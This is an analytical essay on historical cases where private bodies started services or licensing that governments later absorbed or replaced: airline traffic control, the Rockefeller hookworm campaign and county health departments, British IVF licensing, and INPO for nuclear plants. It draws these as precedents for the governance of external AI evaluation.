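By the mid-1930s, Newark and Chicago airports were handling 50 to 60 takeoffs and landings an hour at their busiest. Each airport's controllers cleared planes to land, but nobody kept planes apart on the way to the airport. Pilots waiting to land had to avoid each other, even in bad weather, and near misses became common. *Celebrating 75 Years of Federal Air Traffic Control*, by FAA historian Kraus, describes what happened next.

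In May 1935 a TWA airliner crashed outside Kansas City, killing five people, including Bronson Cutting, a US senator from New Mexico. Congress opened an inquiry. Hamlett's *Flashback* credits the crash with helping to bring about the airlines' control center, and it probably did add pressure. But the Bureau of Air Commerce, formerly the Aeronautics Branch, had already met the airlines on April 8 to discuss collisions, and the crash was not a collision. In March 1936 the Bureau's traffic supervisor wrote that there had still been no major collision disaster, which he attributed to luck.

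While the Bureau studied the problem, TWA, United, American and other airlines made safety agreements with each other for crowded routes such as Chicago to Newark. The Bureau approved the first of these on September 26, 1935. The agreements could not bind anyone else, so in November the Bureau temporarily barred other pilots from deliberately flying in cloud within 25 miles of an airway or an airline airport, with exceptions for planes that carried two-way radio. The government was already using its legal powers to keep outsiders from undermining the airlines' private agreements, a kind of help that UL never had.

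In mid-November 1935 the Bureau's director, Eugene Vidal, held a conference that recommended placing federal flight control officers in six cities. The Bureau had no money for them, so Vidal persuaded the airlines to start at once and promised that the Bureau would take over in 90 to 120 days. American, Eastern, TWA and United opened the Newark center on December 1, according to NATCA's *We Guide You Home*, a history by the controllers' union.

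Controllers wrote incoming flight reports on a blackboard and moved small markers, known as shrimp boats, across a large table map to show where each plane should be. They had no radio link to the pilots, so if two planes seemed likely to come too close, a controller telephoned the airline's dispatcher, who radioed the pilot to change altitude or circle. During the period when the airlines ran the centers, controllers kept only airline traffic apart.

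### From promise to takeover

On March 6, 1936, the Bureau hired Earl Ward to supervise airway traffic control and prepare for the takeover four months later. Ward had been American Airlines' traffic coordinator at Newark and had organized the center there, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control*. Within days he was urging his superior to find the money at once.

Vidal's deadline passed at the end of March, but the airlines carried on and opened two more centers, at Chicago in April and Cleveland in June. On July 6 the Bureau took over all three, and Ward hired their 15 workers.

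The first federal traffic rules for instrument flying on the airways took effect on August 15, less than six weeks later. A civilian pilot who meant to fly by instruments on an airway now needed an instrument rating, a federally licensed plane with two-way radio and approved instruments, and a flight plan. Ward reasoned that a single uncontrolled plane could endanger an airliner, so everyone flying by instruments had to be controlled. Most private pilots had neither the rating nor the equipment, so the rules generally kept them off the airlines' routes. Ward's safety argument seems sound, although the result was convenient for the companies that had founded the centers, and he had come from one of them.

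The takeover went quickly mainly because the Bureau did not need a new law. The 1926 Act already gave the Commerce Department power over traffic rules and aids to navigation, and the November conference had settled what federal controllers should do. The Bureau lacked only money and staff, and the airlines had trained the staff. The sums were small, with salaries for three centers of five people each coming to about $37,000 a year at the Bureau's pay rates. Even so, the Bureau was more than three months late. Kraus does not explain where the money came from, but the Bureau took over the centers six days into a new federal budget year, so a new appropriation is a reasonable guess.

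It was also easy for Ward to hire the airlines' controllers directly, because civil service rules did not cover controllers until later. Modern limits on moving private staff into government would make this harder.

The federal government took much longer to absorb airport towers. Cleveland opened the first one with radio in 1930, and about 20 cities followed within five years. The conference left these towers with the airports, and the government did not begin taking them over until November 1941.

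Under federal control, the system grew faster than the Bureau could staff it. The Bureau had eight centers by May 1937 and 12 by the end of 1939. Controllers at Detroit worked split shifts, and those who lived far from the airport sometimes spent 13 hours a day there. Until 1938 the Bureau gave the centers no engineering support, so the controllers designed much of their own equipment. John Huber built the first flight-progress board, which eventually replaced the blackboard, and Glen Gilbert wrote the first air traffic control manual. Much of this work was apparently done by government employees, so experiment continued after absorption, contrary to what Ball's argument might suggest. It may have helped that nobody in Washington was supplying a standard design.

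### Running a service and judging people

The Newark controllers' job was easier to transfer to the government than the UL inspectors' would have been. Every airline wanted its planes kept away from the others', so the controllers rarely had to act against the interests of the companies that paid them. Making a plane circle could delay a flight by a few minutes, but no company lost its right to fly. After the government took over, the controllers could keep doing the same work at the same map table.

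An agency that absorbs a private certifier takes on its staff and must decide whether to honor the certificates the certifier issued. If the certifier was lenient with the firms that paid it, the agency may be lenient too. The Commerce Department faced neither problem, because UL had stopped certifying aircraft and the 1926 regulations required everyone to submit new applications.

Neither UL nor the Newark controllers really judged their own funders. UL charged owners a small fee, but it worked for insurers, who would have to pay if it was too lenient. Aviation therefore shows that a government can quickly absorb a service that all its funders want, but not how it would absorb a body that passes or fails the companies paying for it. The work of an external evaluator of AI models is much closer to UL's than to the Newark controllers'.

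Taking over a service can also give the government a conflict of interest. The 1926 Act made the Commerce Department responsible for both accident investigations and pilots' beacons and radio aids. According to Time, an investigator told the Senate committee examining air safety that the Bureau had cut costs to a dangerous degree and blamed more than 80 percent of crashes on the weather or the crew. From July 1936 the Bureau also employed the controllers, so it would be investigating its own staff if two planes under their control collided.

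## Hookworm, weather and national income: public services started by nonprofits

Hookworms live in the human intestine and feed on blood, which leaves people anemic and exhausted. In the early twentieth century they infected an estimated 40 percent of people in the American South. In 1909 the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller gave $1 million to create the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission, which ran a five-year campaign against hookworm. The Rockefeller Foundation, his larger charity, then helped counties pay for permanent health departments, and local, state and federal governments gradually took over the cost. Nonprofits also started weather observation and national income statistics, which later became government services.

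### A charity inside the state health boards

The scientist who best understood hookworm, Charles Stiles, already worked for the federal government as a zoologist at the US Public Health Service. He had lobbied for years for a campaign against the disease, but even his own agency did not think it was pressing, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Public Health*. In 1908 he showed his lantern slides to the head of another Rockefeller charity and then to Frederick Gates, Rockefeller's closest adviser. Gates also wanted southern governments to build public health services, and a hookworm campaign might persuade them to, because the disease was cheap to cure and patients recovered quickly. In 1910 only four of twelve southern states had a health board with real legal powers or even a budget.

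The Commission worked through these boards even though they were weak. Together with the state health authorities, it appointed a director of sanitation in each state. The director was a state official, but the Commission paid the field staff, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Sanitary Commission for the Eradication of Hookworm Disease records, 1903-1915*. Nine states began campaigns in 1910, and Kentucky and Texas had joined by 1914. Dr. John Ferrell ran North Carolina's campaign as assistant secretary of the State Board of Health, according to NCpedia's *Ferrell, John Atkinson*.

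The staff first surveyed each state to find where infection was worst. Traveling clinics then visited county fairs and other gatherings, where microscopists examined stool samples on the spot and let the crowd look at the eggs. Seeing them convinced some of the many southerners who thought the disease was a northern hoax. Infected people went home the same day with thymol, a drug that expelled the worms, and Epsom salts. The staff also lectured on building safe privies and wearing shoes, since the larvae enter through bare feet.

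According to the wiki Sanitarc, Gates said the Commission would not go into a county unless the county's officers paid something toward the work from public funds. This got counties used to paying for public health. But the campaign never covered the whole South, and the rule probably left out some of the poorest and least interested counties.

The Commission put its people into state government at the start, so there was no separate organization to absorb when the campaign ended. The AMA's Council and UL's aviation department, by contrast, each had its own staff and rulebook. The Commission's approach would be harder to copy in a federal agency today, because in 1917 Congress barred private bodies from paying federal employees for their government work, after complaints that foundations were doing so at the Bureau of Education.

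### How many people the campaign cured

Infection among rural schoolchildren ranged from under 3 percent in some places to about 90 percent in others, according to M. H. Boerner, the doctor in charge of the Texas campaign, whom *War on the Hookworm* (1912) quotes. Boerner also said that all the infected children had received treatment, which is very hard to believe.

The Commission reported that it and local doctors treated about 700,000 people in five years. But it often counted people as cured once they had received the medicine, and staff rarely checked whether they had taken it. Even in the half of counties with the highest treatment rates, the average rate was only about 11 percent, according to data in Noghanibehambari and Fletcher's *Unhooking the Past*.

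Anyone who was cured could also catch hookworm again. Thymol cleared the worms a patient already had, but the soil around a house without a proper privy stayed infested. Some families could not afford shoes, and some communities resisted privies because they thought privies looked primitive. The Commission's leaders privately understood this and did not expect to eradicate the disease. They used the word "eradication" in the Commission's full name partly because it made the work sound urgent.

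Hookworm has never completely disappeared. *The Hookworm Blues* (Sanders and Goraleski, 2017) describes a study of 24 households in rural Alabama in which 34.5 percent of 55 stool samples tested positive, though none of the participants had traveled abroad. The sample was very small and came from places chosen for their poor sanitation, so the result doesn't estimate the infection rate across the South. But it does show that the parasite can persist where sewage reaches the soil.

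### The dispute over schooling and earnings

The best-known evidence that the campaign worked comes from *Disease and Development* (Bleakley 2007). The economist Hoyt Bleakley reasoned that areas with a lot of hookworm before 1910 had more to gain from the campaign than areas with little, so they should have started catching up soon afterward if it worked. In census records, he found that school enrollment, attendance and literacy rose faster in the heavily infected areas. People from those areas who were young enough to benefit as children also had higher incomes as adults.

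Roodman (2017), in *Replication and Reanalysis of Bleakley (2007)*, rebuilt the study from the original sources and mostly got matching results. Newer census samples, about 100 times larger, then showed that the heavily infected areas had begun catching up in school enrollment before the campaign started. In his reconstruction, adding all of Bleakley's controls for other differences between areas almost eliminated the effect on enrollment. The published version, *A replication study of Bleakley* (2018), reports that the incomes of people born in high- and low-hookworm areas had been converging for decades before the campaign, and finds no convincing sign that the campaign sped this up.

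Roodman did not have Bleakley's data or code, which Bleakley told him were hard to access, so some differences between their results could come from Roodman's reconstruction. But Roodman's objection about timing is serious. Poor areas can catch up with richer ones for many reasons, and a change of pace around 1910 was the main evidence that hookworm treatment was one of them. The census evidence now looks too weak to support a large effect on schooling or income, though the treatment may still have helped the people who took it.

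Noghanibehambari and Fletcher studied lifespan instead, using death records for men who died between 1975 and 2005. They compared men born before and after 1910 in counties where the Commission had treated larger or smaller shares of the population. For men born after the campaign began, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share treated was associated with about 1.3 more months of life. They controlled for a steady trend in each county, which partly addresses objections like Roodman's. However, counties that cooperated with the Commission may also have set up health departments sooner, and it would be hard to separate the two effects with this method.

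### Handing over the county health departments

The campaign formally ended in 1914, when its planned term expired, though some programs continued until June 1915. No disaster or new law prompted the change. The Rockefeller Foundation took over the work and began contributing directly to the budgets of county health departments, which dealt with hookworm, typhoid, infant care and many other health matters. The foundation's first county unit opened in North Carolina in 1916, according to UNC Libraries' *A state held back by its 'low-ebb vitality'* (2009).

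Others had opened such departments before the Foundation became involved. Jefferson County, Kentucky, opened one in 1908 with its own money, and the Public Health Service set one up in Washington state in 1911 to fight typhoid, as Hoehn Velasco (2016) describes in *Explaining Declines in US Rural Mortality, 1910-1933*. The ideal budget was $10,000 for a county of 25,000 people, enough for a medical director, a nurse and an inspector.

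Rockefeller Foundation grants toward running costs usually shrank each year over a fixed period. The county knew from the start that it would pay more each year, and it could see what the department did before covering the full cost. The Foundation worked in much the same way abroad. Its report for 1927 describes health projects in France and Czechoslovakia with set terms of three or five years. In Honduras, the Foundation lent the government an engineer to build a department of sanitary engineering. During 1926 a Honduran engineer gradually took charge while the Foundation's engineer stayed as an adviser, and the agreement ended that December, according to the Foundation's *Annual Report 1926*.

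The Foundation was aiding rural health services in 244 American counties in 1926, according to its president, George Vincent, and in 191 two years later (Vincent 1929). Meanwhile, the number of counties with health departments kept growing, reaching about 600 by 1931, according to Hoehn Velasco. Local money covered most of the cost, but 88 percent of the departments still received some outside funding, from state governments and federal programs as well as foundations, and most counties had needed an outside incentive to start. These totals do not track individual counties, so they do not show how many kept a department after the Foundation's grant ended.

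The departments seem to have saved lives. Hoehn Velasco compared the change in death rates after a county opened one with the change in counties that had not, allowing for the general decline in each state. A department prevented about two infant deaths per 1,000 births, and about eight per 1,000 among Black infants. Rural infant mortality fell from 88 to 62 per 1,000 between 1917 and 1934, and the departments account for 7 to 10 percent of the decline over the period she studied.

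The federal government eventually shared the cost with local governments. In 1934 it gave $1 million for rural health units, more than a third of what the Foundation had spent on rural health in the United States by 1939. The Social Security Act of 1935 then provided regular federal grants for public health. By 1939 more than 1,370 counties had full-time health directors, and the Foundation was pulling back. The hookworm campaign had started within months of Rockefeller's gift, but substantial federal money took 25 years to arrive, and it came during the Depression, when the federal government was taking on many new responsibilities.

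The Foundation deserves only part of the credit for what governments built in these years. Many states evidently set up sanitary engineering divisions without its help. According to its 1926 report, 18 state health boards had sanitary engineers or engineering divisions in 1915, and all but four states had such divisions by the end of 1926. The Foundation had helped only 12 states with this work since 1922, and some of those were improving divisions they already had.

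Government took over mainly the cost of the departments, along with ways of running them. Some staff moved from government to the Foundation, including Ferrell, who left North Carolina's health board to direct the Foundation's public health work in the United States. Records passed to government as well. In 1936 the Public Health Service published Ferrell and Mead's *History of county health organizations in United States, 1908-33*, which the Foundation's staff had prepared and which later supplied Hoehn Velasco's data. The main loss was probably the concentrated attack on hookworm, since a county department had many other diseases to deal with.

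### Weather observers and national income

The Smithsonian Institution was only partly an outside body, because Congress had created it in 1846 to carry out a British scientist's bequest. Its first secretary, Joseph Henry, started a network of volunteer weather observers in the late 1840s, and by 1860 about 500 of them were sending in monthly reports. Telegraph companies transmitted daily observations for free, and Henry used these to make a public weather map. The Civil War badly disrupted the network.

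In February 1870, after storms had sunk many ships on the Great Lakes, Congress told the War Department to collect weather observations by telegraph and warn of storms. The Army's Signal Service copied Henry's method but used its own soldiers, and made its first simultaneous observations that November. Henry's volunteers carried on separately until he transferred them to the Signal Service in 1874.

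National income statistics started with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization founded in 1920. It published estimates of the country's total income from 1921. During the Depression the government had no adequate figures of its own, and in June 1932 the Senate asked the Commerce Department to produce some. The department borrowed Simon Kuznets, an NBER economist, to direct the work. His report in January 1934 showed that national income had fallen by about half since 1929.

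Kuznets went back to his own research, but Robert Nathan, who had worked with him on the report, stayed to run the department's income section. The department therefore gained a method and someone who knew how to use it, while the NBER remained private. In the 1940s officials changed the method, adopting a measure of output that counted military spending, over Kuznets's objections. Government had not locked in the first version, perhaps because no company's legal obligations depended on how the department defined income. Ball fears that it will lock in the first version of AI rules.

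### Services that people could refuse

None of these programs had to force an unwilling company to do anything. Volunteers who measured rainfall could stop whenever they wanted. The NBER did depend on compulsion indirectly, because it used tax returns and censuses that the government had already required people and firms to complete. In this respect, all of the programs resembled the airlines' traffic control centers more than a body that can keep a product off the market.

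The hookworm campaign came closest to needing such power, because the Commission wanted people to build privies but could not order them to. Privies mattered for more than hookworm, since *How the Struggle for Public Health in the Jim Crow South* points out that many deadlier diseases thrived in the same poor sanitary conditions. The Commission and the Foundation mostly used persuasion, along with some embarrassment. In Mississippi, newspapers printed an honor roll of families whose latrines met the State Board of Health's standard, and in one county staff marked those homes on a large public map. The Better Business Bureaus similarly used publicity against dishonest advertisers.

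County health departments did have some power to compel. They inspected milk and food, kept infectious children out of school and imposed quarantines. The Foundation could help pay for this work because the health officers were public officials whose authority came from state and local law.

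## British fertility treatment, 1985 to 1991: a voluntary licensing body replaced by a statutory one

In vitro fertilization (IVF) means fertilizing an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in a woman's womb. The first IVF birth was in England in July 1978, but no British law controlled the technique until August 1991. From 1985, a voluntary body licensed IVF clinics and research on human embryos. Its founders meant it to operate only until Parliament created a statutory authority, which replaced it in 1991.

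British fertility treatment is the closest precedent for building a regulator outside government and absorbing it later, though the voluntary licensing body was only partly outside the state. Its two founders were the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds British medical research with public money, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), the professional body for the doctors involved.

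### The Warnock report and the threat of a ban

The MRC had not always supported IVF. It declined to fund a 1971 application from Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, whose work later led to the first IVF birth, and much of the profession thought it unethical to transfer an embryo without evidence that the child would be healthy. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011), a history that draws on the MRC's archives, reports that attitudes softened after 1978.

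In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee's July 1984 report made 63 recommendations, including a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research, and a legal ban on research on live embryos more than 14 days after fertilization. Warnock later called these the two best things the committee did, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*.

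When the House of Lords debated the report on October 31, most of the peers who spoke firmly opposed embryo research, and one called it murder "in a moral sense". Within a week, MRC officials were discussing a voluntary licensing scheme. An internal memo noted that an MRC advisory group had already suggested interim licensing with the RCOG, whose president was concerned about how strongly the Lords felt. The memo's author also understood that Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and meant to raise self-regulation with both organizations as an urgent matter. By November 7 the head of the MRC was taking the discussions forward.

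On December 5, 1984, the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient, and would have required doctors to get a minister's permission to fertilize an egg outside the body. The bill had its second reading, the first vote on its principle, on February 15, 1985. That morning an MP presented a petition from more than 1,000 people in Kettering calling for laws to protect embryos, according to Parliament's official record, Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985). MPs backed Powell's bill by 238 votes to 66.

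The MRC and the RCOG founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority (VLA) in March 1985, according to the AIM25 archive catalog entry *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. Peter Braude, a doctor and embryo researcher who campaigned against Powell's bill, recalled in 2023 that the VLA first met three days before the bill. He was speaking at a conference of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of that campaign. On either account, the plan for the VLA was about a month older than the bill.

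Powell's opponents defeated his bill at a late stage by making long speeches until it ran out of time; voluntary licensing did not defeat it.

### Licensing without legal force

The VLA issued separate licenses for treatment and for research on human eggs, sperm and embryos. Each center submitted an application, including specific proposals for any research, and members of the authority normally visited the center before deciding. The members included lay people as well as doctors and scientists. The VLA's guidelines kept to Warnock's 14-day limit. In December 1986 an MP asked for a statement on the licensing regulations for embryo research. The minister had no regulations to describe and pointed to the VLA's guidelines, according to Hansard's *Embryonic Research*.

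The VLA worked from MRC premises in London and was cheap to run, costing £82,000 in 1985–86. The MRC expected the next year to cost slightly less. When an MP asked how much was public money, the minister could not say precisely, because the RCOG had agreed to pay a share but had not settled the amount (Hansard, 1986). By 1990 the Department of Health was also contributing. The authority had licensed 50 treatment centers by 1991, of which the National Health Service (NHS) wholly funded three, 28 were wholly private, and 19 were mixed (Hansard, 1991).

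Centers did not legally need a license, but researchers who ignored the VLA risked losing MRC money, and doctors risked their professional standing. The threat to funding can't have meant much to a private clinic that did no research. Private clinics may have joined partly because the Powell vote had shown how close Parliament was to a ban, so one scandal could have ended everybody's work. A license probably also reassured patients.

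Professional pressure did not work on everybody. *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, Montgomery's 1991 article on the new law, refers to the VLA's difficulties with practitioners who were confident enough in their work to disregard their peers. One source of dispute was the number of embryos a doctor should transfer at once. Transferring more improves the chance of pregnancy, but it also makes triplets and quadruplets more likely, with greater risks to the babies. The VLA could refuse to license a clinic over this, but the clinic could lawfully keep operating.

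The scheme also left out artificial insemination with donor sperm, which was more common than IVF. The authority approved centers for IVF and for egg and embryo donation (Hansard, 1990), so a clinic that offered only donor insemination had no reason to apply. In 1988 a minister put the number of children born each year through donor insemination at 1,500 to 2,000 (Hansard, 1988). IVF produced 956 live births that year.

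Patients could not use the authority to choose a clinic. In July 1990 Lord Kennet asked the government whether a patient could learn a licensed clinic's success rate from the authority before starting treatment. He said that about five clinics had success rates below 6 percent over three years, and that one well-established center had a rate below 2 percent in 1988. The minister replied that clinics gave their results in confidence, so the authority published only combined figures, according to Hansard (1990). The average live birth rate in 1988 was 9.1 percent. This was a failing, but a voluntary body probably could not have avoided it, since clinics that disliked publication could have stopped sending their results.

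### Why Parliament took six years

Parliament could legislate on reproduction quickly if its members agreed. In 1985 it passed a law against commercial surrogacy agencies with what a minister later called unanimous agreement (Hansard, 1990). It could not legislate as quickly on embryo research because the two sides disagreed on principle. As Montgomery explains, people who believe that an embryo has the same moral status as an adult cannot compromise on research without abandoning their position.

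Ministers were reluctant to make government policy out of a matter of conscience, so they consulted the public again in December 1986. 70 percent of respondents supported a statutory licensing body of the kind Warnock had recommended. In November 1987 the government published plans for a law that would create this body, with two alternative clauses on research, one banning it and the other allowing it under strict controls. According to Hansard (1987), MPs and peers would choose between the clauses in a free vote, without instructions from their parties. The VLA became the Interim Licensing Authority (ILA) in December 1988, and the government introduced its bill about a year later.

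Meanwhile, ministers came to rely on the voluntary authority for basic facts. The health department first responded to the VLA's work by saying only that it had noted the annual report "with interest" (Hansard, 1986). Two years later, when an MP asked which Scottish hospitals could provide IVF, the minister named the four centers the VLA had approved (Hansard, 1988). In January 1990 the government still did not know how many laboratories were fertilizing human eggs, and referred Lord Kennet to the ILA's annual reports.

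This is roughly what Leicht fears from private governance of AI, that officials will not keep up with a technology if somebody else is watching it. The dependence did no obvious harm here, perhaps because ministers had already committed to a public authority. But the ILA may have made it easier for them to wait. In October 1989, more than five years after Warnock had recommended a statutory authority, the MP Harriet Harman asked whether the government would put the authority on a statutory basis, and the minister promised legislation "at the earliest opportunity" (Hansard, 1989).

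### Buying time, or protecting researchers

The VLA can be seen as having given Parliament time to write a good law, or as having protected researchers from a stricter one.

The MRC memo is strong evidence for the second view. In it, officials discussed licensing as an answer to hostile politicians, alongside public relations and letters to newspapers. The two sponsors also campaigned for the research that their authority licensed. The head of the MRC wrote to The Times on the eve of the Powell vote, and the MRC later assigned a member of staff to help the scientists lobby. The RCOG's president joined the lobbying. The MRC was funding two embryo research programs that Powell's bill would have made illegal. This conflict of interest was more direct than the one Weil sees in certifiers paid by developers, because the MRC wanted the research to continue for its own reasons.

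The extra years helped the researchers. In 1985 they began to stress that embryo research could lead to preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test an embryo for inherited disease before transferring it. Powell objected to research that destroyed embryos but not to such tests, and his position split his own side. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 percent when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. Powell's allies demanded to see actual projects, and work on PGD increased sharply from 1986. Five days before the Commons voted on research in April 1990, a Hammersmith Hospital team led by Robert Winston, one of the scientists who had lobbied, announced the first pregnancy after PGD.

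Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the political fight caused the surge in PGD research. Martin Johnson has a stake in this account, since he and Braude started the scientists' campaign. The surge also coincided with the arrival of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying tiny amounts of DNA, which researchers discussed at two meetings on PGD in late 1986. Theodosiou and Johnson reply that animal researchers had managed similar tests without this technique. Politics and the new technique probably both mattered. The Hammersmith pregnancy could not have happened in time for the vote if Powell's bill had passed in 1985 and stopped the research.

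It is harder to say how much of this the VLA caused. Embryo research was already lawful, so scientists did not need the VLA's permission to continue. MPs also voted for Powell's bill even though the MRC and the RCOG were setting up a licensing scheme. The VLA probably contributed most by making delay acceptable to ministers, and it may also have shown MPs that licensing could work. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in PGD and IVF clinics, describes the creation of a statutory authority as crucial to the law's passage, because the authority was to make scientists publicly accountable.

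Both views of the VLA seem to be right. Licensing protected researchers from a ban that the Commons might well have passed in 1985. It also placed limits on work that had no legal limits, and the law that followed kept the 14-day limit and made unlicensed work a crime. Parliament kept the option of a ban until the end, since the bill contained a clause that would have imposed one. But the wait made a ban harder to defend, because by January 1988 well over 1,000 British children had been born through IVF, which depended on the research that would be banned. The Kettering petitioners, who believed that each embryo was a living human being, would have seen those years as official tolerance of killing.

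### What passed to the new authority

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* became law on November 1, 1990. It made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a license, and it established the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to grant licenses. No license could allow anyone to keep an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that forms at about 14 days. The Warnock committee had recommended this limit six years earlier, and it was then a voluntary guideline until the Act made it law.

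Unlike the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, the change did not follow a disaster. The government had been committed to legislation since 1987, and it began setting up the new authority before the bill had passed. Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology* records that in July 1990 the health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, named a provisional chair and deputy so that preparations could begin, and said he hoped the ILA would carry on with the same vigor until the HFEA was ready. The HFEA started work as soon as the Act became law and took on its full powers on August 1, 1991. Hansard's *Embryology Authority* records that a minister announced that date at the ILA's annual meeting.

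The HFEA had new leaders. Its chair, Colin Campbell, was a legal scholar who ran Nottingham University, and his deputy, Lady Brittan, was a magistrate and a member of the Equal Opportunities Commission. Neither was a fertility doctor or an embryologist. This fitted a minister's promise to the Commons that the government would aim for an authority weighted neither for nor against embryo research (Hansard, 1988). It is less clear how many of the ILA's members and staff moved to the HFEA.

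Every center had to apply to the HFEA for a new license, even if it already had one from the ILA. HFEA's *Chair's letter* (1991) of June 19 set out a transitional year. During that year, an ILA license had legal effect only for researchers. Those who held one could continue their licensed projects until the HFEA reached a decision, while those without one had to stop. Treatment centers could continue their existing work whether or not the ILA had approved them, provided they applied by August 1.

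The HFEA accepted the old research licenses only for as long as it needed to assess the projects itself. This is a sensible way to handle inherited certificates, a problem that never arose with UL. Canceling every license at once would have halted the work.

The HFEA wrote its own code of practice. It published a draft in March 1991 and invited comments from the centers it would regulate, among others. The code then needed a minister's approval before going to Parliament, according to Hansard (1991). Breaking the code was not in itself a crime, but the HFEA could consider a breach when deciding whether to revoke a license. It could also issue binding directions. Doctors could no longer ignore the regulator, because a center that lost its license could not lawfully continue.

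The MRC, the RCOG and the Department of Health had funded the ILA, whereas the HFEA raised part of its budget from license fees, starting at £250 for treatment and £100 for research, with further fees to follow. In *Chair's letter*, Campbell (1991) told the centers apologetically that ministers and the Treasury had decided the total only on July 8, about three weeks before licensing began. The same letter limited the first licenses to one year because longer ones would have caused legal and administrative trouble, although the Act allowed up to five years for treatment.

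Some of the VLA's papers stayed with the RCOG, including applications, minutes and reports of visits from 1985 and 1986. The AIM25 catalog also mentions a 1999 agreement to destroy unsuccessful applications. If that covered fertility centers, some of the best evidence of how strict the VLA was has been lost. *Human In Vitro Fertilization* (1993), a book-length history of voluntary licensing, was written with access to the VLA's records before that agreement. The HFEA began a compulsory register of donors, patients and treatment outcomes, and its *Chair's letter* (1991) of July 24 made filling in its forms a condition of every license.

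Legal force made a difference within a year. By July 1992, 157 centers had applied for licenses, and the HFEA had refused four of them, two for treatment and two for research, according to The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992). It gave others provisional licenses on condition that they improved, and closed a clinic that was using fresh sperm without testing the donors for HIV. The 157 applicants are not comparable with the ILA's 50, because the Act also covered donor insemination and the storage of eggs and sperm. But the voluntary scheme's narrower scope had left out dangers such as untested donor sperm. Campbell said he was prepared to publish clinics' success rates side by side if the data were good enough, and the HFEA's website now lets patients compare clinics.

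### A body that was meant to be temporary

The founders of the Voluntary Licensing Authority (VLA) said at the start that a public authority should replace it. Some proposals for AI would similarly begin with voluntary testing and make it mandatory later.

The declaration seems to have made the handover easier. The ILA had no claim to become the permanent regulator, and the government could learn from it without accepting its decisions. It also helped that the Warnock committee had described the permanent authority before the VLA existed. The AMA's Council and UL's aviation department had no such plan to work toward. HFEA's *IVF is 40* says the regulator's responsibility was "delegated" to the voluntary authority in the interim, which suggests more legal standing than it had, since Parliament had delegated nothing. But the wording does reflect how far everyone treated the VLA as a stand-in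 for the permanent body they expected.

The VLA's weakness was that it had no fixed end date, unlike the Rockefeller Foundation's grants to county health departments. It would last until Parliament acted, and nobody could say when that would be. A small authority with patient sponsors and low costs could tolerate a six-year wait, but six years would be a long time to rely on voluntary cooperation in an industry where some firms had more to gain by refusing.

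The Act avoided some of the lock-in that Ball fears when government gives rules legal force. It wrote a few prohibitions into law, such as the limit on keeping embryos and a ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus, meant to prevent cloning. It left most other questions to the HFEA, whose code could change without a new statute, and ministers could adjust the boundaries by regulation. Montgomery saw this as the Act's main achievement, because Parliament had created a place to work out compromises instead of trying to settle the arguments itself. The HFEA still inspects and licenses Britain's fertility clinics.

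Other parts of the Act aged less well. Braude told the Progress Educational Trust's conference that it said little about patient care and was based on the assumption that the NHS would pay for most IVF. But the ILA's 1991 report showed that more than half of the centers it licensed were already wholly private. Parliament did not thoroughly revise the Act until 2008.

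## US nuclear power and electricity: industry bodies formed after accidents

American power companies have twice set up a private safety organization after an accident. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the owners of nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade their plants. INPO still does this, though it has no legal power over the owners. In 1968, after a blackout across the Northeast, electric utilities formed the National Electric Reliability Council, later the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which writes rules for running the high-voltage grid. For almost four decades, utilities could break those rules without penalty. After a larger blackout in 2003, Congress made the rules binding, but NERC stayed private.

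### How INPO grades a plant

Nobody died at Three Mile Island, but the industry later canceled nearly 100 reactors that it had planned or started building. That figure comes from 2010 testimony by James Ellis, then chief executive of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the consulting firm StoneTurn reprinted in a 2011 report on safety at nuclear workplaces. In October 1979, the presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that a plant could obey every regulation and still be unsafe, and it told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities had already incorporated INPO by then. According to *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's history of INPO's early years, they also hoped to avoid stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

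Rees's title echoes a remark by the utility executive Bill Lee, quoted in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI Insight* (1999), that utilities are "all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us." Utilities were tied together financially as well as politically. Devanney, a blogger who favors nuclear power, points out that the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, in effect makes reactor owners each other's insurers.

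INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes people on loan from other utilities, watches the staff at work and reviews maintenance, radiation protection and management. At the end, INPO briefs the company's chief executive in person, in front of the managers responsible. By 2010 it had carried out nearly 1,200 evaluations. It had about 400 staff and an annual budget of $99 million, most of it from members' dues.

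Since the mid-1980s INPO has also given each plant a confidential rating, with 5 as the worst. In a closed session at INPO's annual conference for chief executives, they see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. StoneTurn, drawing on Rees, calls this "management by embarrassment."

A poor rating also costs money, because the industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership. Underwriters' Laboratories had tried to regulate early aviation through insurance, but aircraft owners could fly without it. Ellis testified that after Three Mile Island every nuclear plant had to carry insurance through the industry's insurer, so an owner could not avoid INPO by going uninsured.

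Unlike the NRC, INPO cannot order a plant to close, but several times in its first 15 years it pressed operators into shutting down or delaying a restart. The NRC reads INPO's assessments to check whether its own inspectors have missed anything. It also accepts some INPO programs as a way of meeting federal requirements, which is as close as INPO has come to statutory recognition.

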